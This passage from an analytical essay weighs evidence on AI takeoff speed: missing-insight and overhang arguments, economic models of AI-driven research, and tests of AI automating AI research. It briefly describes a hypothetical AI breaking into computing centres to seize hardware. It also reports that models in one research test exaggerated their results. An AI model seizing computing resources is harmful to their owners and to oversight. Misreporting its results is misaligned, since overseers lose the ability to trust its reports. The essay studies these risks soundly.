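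Christiano's essay had already addressed the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. He argued that evolution hadn't selected animals for usefulness, so their usefulness could change abruptly as a side effect of selection for something else. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so he expected usefulness to improve more smoothly. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance, because a difference between evolution and engineering doesn't show how AI ability will grow. In his view, the human case shows that a small design change can add many abilities at once.

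Yudkowsky is right that having 95% of the parts doesn't guarantee even 10% of the effect, but his examples don't establish how often the missing parts matter that much. Commercial AI has developed more as Christiano expected. Companies have sold one imperfect generation of language models after another, and the income has helped pay for the next.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten post, illustrates Christiano's view with British economic output, which followed a smooth curve through the Industrial Revolution. That curve is weak evidence about any one technology because, as Hanson had said of national economies, a total that combines thousands of innovations will look smooth even if some of them were large.

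Byrnes has a more specific reason to think that weak versions would go almost unnoticed. Language models learn mainly by imitating human writing, which makes them useful early but makes it hard for them to go beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, the way DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games from scratch. Until it could do something that language models couldn't, few people would pay for it or take much notice of it. Getting that far would be most of the difficulty. Byrnes thinks that the remaining step to superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of research, over at most about two calendar years, and would not require recursive self-improvement.

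He also challenges anyone who expects a smooth takeoff to name an obstacle that would take a long time to remove and would keep the new AI from becoming superintelligent, but would still let it be impressive. He can't think of one. He adds that if researchers did get stuck, they could search some 100,000 neuroscience papers for the brain's remaining tricks.

The commenter suggested inefficiency as a possible factor. Developers would also probably combine the new method with language models, or train it partly by imitation, to get useful results sooner. In chess and Go, programs took many years to pass through the range of human skill. From AlphaGo Zero's training record, the commenter estimated that going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play would take 30 to 300 times more compute.

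If a human-level system needs only one gaming card, 300 times as much compute is a modest purchase for any AI company, and the step could take weeks. It might take many years if the first human-level system already fills the largest data centre in the world. So much of the disagreement about speed is about how much compute early versions of the new method would need.

### Copying the finished system

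Some people see the ease of copying a trained model as a cause of sudden change in its own right.

AI Impacts considers it a confusion to think that cheap copying could cause a jump in AI ability. Every software company can copy its products cheaply, and this rarely causes a discontinuity, because a new program usually replaces copies of a slightly worse one. A better audio player may spread to millions of computers, but those computers already had audio players. Human-level AI would spread very quickly if it appeared in a world with nothing close to it, but its appearance would already be a jump, which copying would only make larger.

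The 2019 thread describes a possible exception, in which an AI might break into a computing centre, expand into it and use the extra power to break into better-defended ones. An AI slightly below the necessary skill would be caught early, so a small gain in ability that let it keep going would produce a huge gain in hardware. One participant recalled the counterargument that slightly weaker AI systems would already have broken into the easy targets.

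### The historical record

AI Impacts compared these arguments with the history of other technologies. It reported that it had verified around five cases in which a single advance was worth more than about ten years of earlier progress on a measure people cared about. It knew of several other likely cases and had not finished looking. A 2007 jump in computer chess, worth a little over five years of progress, and the 1998 CPLEX release, worth about four, both fall short of the ten-year threshold. AI Impacts concluded that large discontinuities are very rare and that nothing about AI clearly makes one more likely.

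Someone who believes in a missing insight could object that this count makes jumps look rarer than they are. Five cases are hard to interpret without knowing how many technologies the researchers examined, and over what period. The count also leaves out every measure that started from zero, even though one might look for a jump in the first entry in a new class of technology. AI Impacts replies that an important new technology would also cause a jump in some broader, older measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, but acknowledges that its search may have missed such cases.

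Choosing which technologies to compare is also difficult. Most have never depended on a single theoretical discovery, so their smooth progress is weak evidence about one that does. Limiting the comparison to technologies that did leaves too few cases to estimate reliably how often such a discovery leads to a jump.

In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger looked for overhangs more directly, in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* He wanted to know what would happen if governments halted AI development for some years while chips kept improving, so he looked for technologies in which an outside event had stopped progress while a key input, such as engines for cars, kept improving. An overhang would appear as a steady trend, then a pause, then a burst of growth back to the trend. He used several hundred graphs from 135 entries in a database of technology costs and production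 and 21 AI Impacts case studies.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and rapid progress resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car took the record for the first time. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. The record then rose very fast for two years, though not quite back to its old trend, before progress paused again. Few people spent much money on record-breaking cars. Heninger suspected that if the record had been more important, somebody would have fitted a jet engine sooner and progress would have been steadier.

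He concluded that such overhangs are at least uncommon, but most of his explanations concern bans. Governments seldom lift bans completely, investors and skilled workers move elsewhere, and chipmakers would develop chips more slowly if they lost their AI customers. None of this applies when researchers only lack an idea, because the money, the people and the demand for chips can all remain.

Heninger excluded pauses that had technical causes, which are closer to the missing-insight case. The graph that best fitted his pattern was for optical fibre. Its performance had grown steadily through several generations of design, then stalled, then grown very quickly until it was back on trend. Most new generations had required one significant change, but the one after the stall required three at once and didn't work until engineers had made all of them. So a partial solution can be nearly useless,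 as the missing-insight version of the argument requires. But the breakthrough only returned optical fibre to its long-run trend, while a fast takeoff would require AI to rise far above its long-run trend.

Heninger also noticed that jumps in technology more often follow accelerating progress than a pause. This counts somewhat against the original version of the missing-insight argument, in which AI stays stuck until the idea arrives. It counts less against Byrnes, who expects the new method to stay obscure while language models keep improving.

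## Could capable AI quickly use up a backlog of improvements?

The backlog version of the argument requires both AI that can do AI research, the ability Yudkowsky expected to bring a jump, and a backlog of improvements for that AI to find. The size of the backlog limits how far ability can rise on existing hardware. The speed depends on how much work each improvement takes and whether each one helps produce the next. A large backlog could therefore take decades to use up, and a feedback loop could end within months because no improvements were left.

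### Research that feeds on itself

Economists of innovation have a standard model for this. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency and *L* the amount of research labour. The proportional growth rate of *A*, its percentage growth per month, is then proportional to

*L*<sup>a</sup> / *A*<sup>b</sup>.

The exponent *a* measures how much extra labour helps. It is usually below 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

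Suppose *b* is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes four months. If the workforce never grew, each doubling would take about 1.4 times as long as the one before, and ten doublings, roughly a 1,000-fold gain, would take 25 years. AI companies have avoided this slowdown by adding researchers and chips.

If AI does the research, an improvement that doubles efficiency lets the same chips run about twice as many AI researchers, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*. Each doubling of *A* then takes 2<sup>b−a</sup> times as long as the last, so growth speeds up if *a* is greater than *b* and slows down if *a* is less than *b*.

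| *a* (with *b* = 0.5) | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.1 months | 30 months |
| 0.5 | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.4 | 7.5 months | 56 months |

Four months is close to the current doubling time, since efficiency that grows sixfold a year doubles every 4.6 months. So even in the top row, the feedback loop alone takes two and a half years to use up a 1,000-fold backlog, which is only a little faster than steady progress.

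But there would also be very many AI researchers from the start. If their arrival immediately made research eight times faster, the 30 months would shrink to under four and the 56 months to seven. For a backlog of this size, the initial speed-up matters more than whether *a* exceeds *b*, so showing that the feedback loop would die out does not rule out a fast takeoff.

The exponents matter far more if the backlog is enormous. With the same eightfold start and constant exponents, a gain of 10<sup>16</sup> would take about seven months when *a* is 0.6 and about 22 years when it is 0.4.

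### Estimates of speed and size

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) puts numbers into a model of this kind. The model starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much research labour, but Forethought's median estimate is that software progress would become only 8 times faster, with a range from 2 to 32, because the company would have no more chips for experiments and much of the extra labour would duplicate other work.

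The evidence for the speed-up is mostly opinion. Five AI researchers who answered a survey expected such systems to speed up overall AI progress by 2 to 20 times. When they estimated each source of the speed-up separately, their answers were almost three times higher.

Forethought expresses the returns to research as *r*, the ratio of *a* to *b*. It estimates that *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, the same ratio as in the top row of the table. It gives about a 60% chance that progress would keep accelerating after the initial speed-up, at least for a while.

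Forethought puts the ceiling on training efficiency 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above that of the first AI that can automate the research. About four of those come from a comparison with people: if that AI took 10<sup>28</sup> operations to train, its training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. Byrnes's low-compute method, if it exists, would need even less compute than that. The remaining orders of magnitude come from guesses about better data and learning algorithms better than the brain's, and Forethought calls this a massive uncertainty.

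Its overall forecast is a 60% chance that software alone would fit more than three years of recent AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten years' worth. Three years of progress means about a 1,000-fold rise in effective compute, so 60% is roughly the chance that AI would use up the store in the worked example within a year. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has given roughly even odds that a software-only feedback loop would sustain itself.

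Forethought's model begins after full automation, whereas *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether today's partial automation is already enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. The paper measures AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which builds on Ho and colleagues' scale. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are one point apart on this index. On the paper's figures, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%.

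Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure at about 9% per point. Engineers at Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive, while in early 2025 there was no clear evidence of any gain. The best model's score rose by 16 points in between, which works out to a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain from each point is rising, so an average over the period may understate the current gain per point.

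The 15% threshold is uncertain, partly because it assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If efficiency grows sixfold and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 9%, which matches the current estimate. Research effort may also have grown faster than the calculation assumes, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation therefore can't show whether AI is above or below the threshold.

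### Compute for finding and using improvements

The main objection to the backlog version of the argument is that research takes chips as well as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of its models. A million AI researchers with no more chips than before would spend much of their time waiting for results.

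How much limited compute would slow capable AI depends on how well thought can replace experiments. Forethought's model assumes that extra labour always helps, even when compute is fixed. If research needs labour and compute in nearly fixed proportions, extra labour soon stops helping. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but the results were inconclusive. In interviews, researchers guessed that with a tenth of their compute they would progress only 40% more slowly. This suggests that labour can replace much of the compute, but none of the researchers had tried working with so little.

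Forethought's earlier report on automated research also considered training time. If training a new model takes months, efficiency can't double every two weeks. The report answers both problems by arguing that better algorithms also let experiments and training runs use less compute and finish sooner. That works if small, quick experiments predict well how large models will behave.

Many improvements "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale," according to a researcher who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (quoted by Epoch AI). Others help much more in large models than in small ones. In a guest article for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson described testing several improvements on a small language model with 165 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Layer normalization and two other methods that work at any scale together reduced the compute needed by a factor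 of 3.5. Published estimates for the transformer design in large models range from a factor of 10 to 50. Josephson estimated that advances like the transformer, whose benefit depends on the amount of compute used, account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea more thoroughly. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) had estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern components from a small transformer to see how much each contributed, and trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, at a range of sizes.

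Small-scale experiments, combined with published estimates for untested improvements, accounted for less than a 100-fold gain in total. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, from about 8-fold to 29-fold within the experiments. Extended to the scale of 2023, the results imply a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data together account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

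Much of the apparent progress in algorithms may have come from developers running a few old ideas on more and more chips. If so, past efficiency gains overstate what researchers could find with a fixed number of chips. In an extreme example from Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency of the same series of models improves by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers.

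Their experiments also show that improvements overlap. Multiplying the gains from each change predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold improvement. Multiplying the expected gains from a list of promising ideas will therefore probably overestimate the size of an overhang.

However, the experiments were tiny. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figure requires extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The study also stopped at 2023 and left out reinforcement learning.

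Tom Davidson (2026), who co-wrote Forethought's earlier report, accepts the objection in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* but thinks its effect is small. He argues that the bias depends on how much compute grows between an algorithm's discovery and the measurement of its benefit. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2025 and a better one with three times as many in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match the new model, so the measured gain is about 3.3-fold. At the 2025 scale, the new algorithms might still be 2.5 times as efficient as the old ones, which is most of the measured gain.

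Davidson's point is good because an overhang consists of improvements that work on existing chips, and AI companies now have many chips. They can run an algorithm that needs 10<sup>25</sup> operations before its benefit appears. The correction is small only if companies measure progress over short periods. Davidson guesses that they do, and he asks them to publish the data. The correction also concerns gains that researchers have already found, and finding the next ones may take many large experiments.

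Cunningham and colleagues add that developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were expanding their compute and had little reason to look for others. AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would have a strong reason to look for methods that work at their current scale, but nobody knows how many such methods exist.

### What measured progress can show

Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate is one of several. Epoch AI's survey found published estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including margins of error. Epoch AI's own best guess was tenfold, with an 80% chance of a value between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated 16-fold to 60-fold by tracking the least compute needed to match an existing model's ability.

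Catching up is easier than advancing, partly because a small model can learn from a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. A developer can't use this method to go beyond the best existing model, so fast catch-up is weak evidence of how much the leading AI could improve itself.

Some of the measured gain also comes from better training data. Epoch AI notes that tenfold yearly progress would make DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. The two models' designs don't seem different enough to explain that. If AI can write better exercises and training examples for its successors, it may be able to work through this part of the backlog without much larger training runs. Progress would be slower if it depended on knowledge that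 only people or real-world experiments can supply.

The best evidence that large gains don't require much more training compute comes from Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in ability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. That is less than five times the compute used for GPT-4, which was far less capable. It is hard to explain this difference by extra compute alone. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so Anthropic may have needed a great deal of it to find those algorithms.

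All these figures measure how fast developers have made improvements, not how many are left. One would expect a high rate from a large backlog, but also from a smaller one that a rapidly growing industry is using up.

A change in the rate of progress is more informative, though it can have many causes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A productive new technique can therefore speed up progress even when people do the research.

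OpenAI's data show a much sharper change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses how well 13 of the company's models predicted text from its own codebase after the first stage of training. Since February 2026, the error has fallen about seven times faster than from 2022 to 2025. This could be an early sign of AI speeding up research, but more compute, a new technique or training data that more closely resembles OpenAI's code could also explain it. The trend alone isn't enough to tell which is responsible.

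### Can AI find the improvements yet?

A more direct test is to ask AI to find an improvement that people have already found. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked leading models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In the paper's method, an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, even though their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The models' reports also exaggerated their results.

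This evidence is unusually clear because people had already found the improvement, so it certainly existed. The models had more than enough skilled labour and still couldn't get much out of the backlog. But the test covers only one invention, and newer models have since appeared. Two of them did better, though they already knew about the human method and still didn't fully solve the task.

AI does better when it can easily check its own progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, studied agents trying to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found some improvements very cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars. People continued to make progress at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents seem to have found the easy improvements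 quickly and then got stuck, so the backlog they could use was much smaller than the full one.

Uneven ability of this kind could produce a short burst of progress. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, training would only become twice as efficient. To go further, AI would have to improve the other process too. In comparisons Anthropic published, its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for its 2025 models. This suggests AI is also getting better at choosing what to work on, though choosing well between options is easier than inventing a new method.

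Companies differ on how much AI has sped up their work, and statements from the same company sometimes conflict. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its overall progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true if the help mainly offset the growing difficulty of research, as the model predicts when *b* is large. They could also reflect different definitions, or a real change within a few weeks.

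Outsiders can't easily check this. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.
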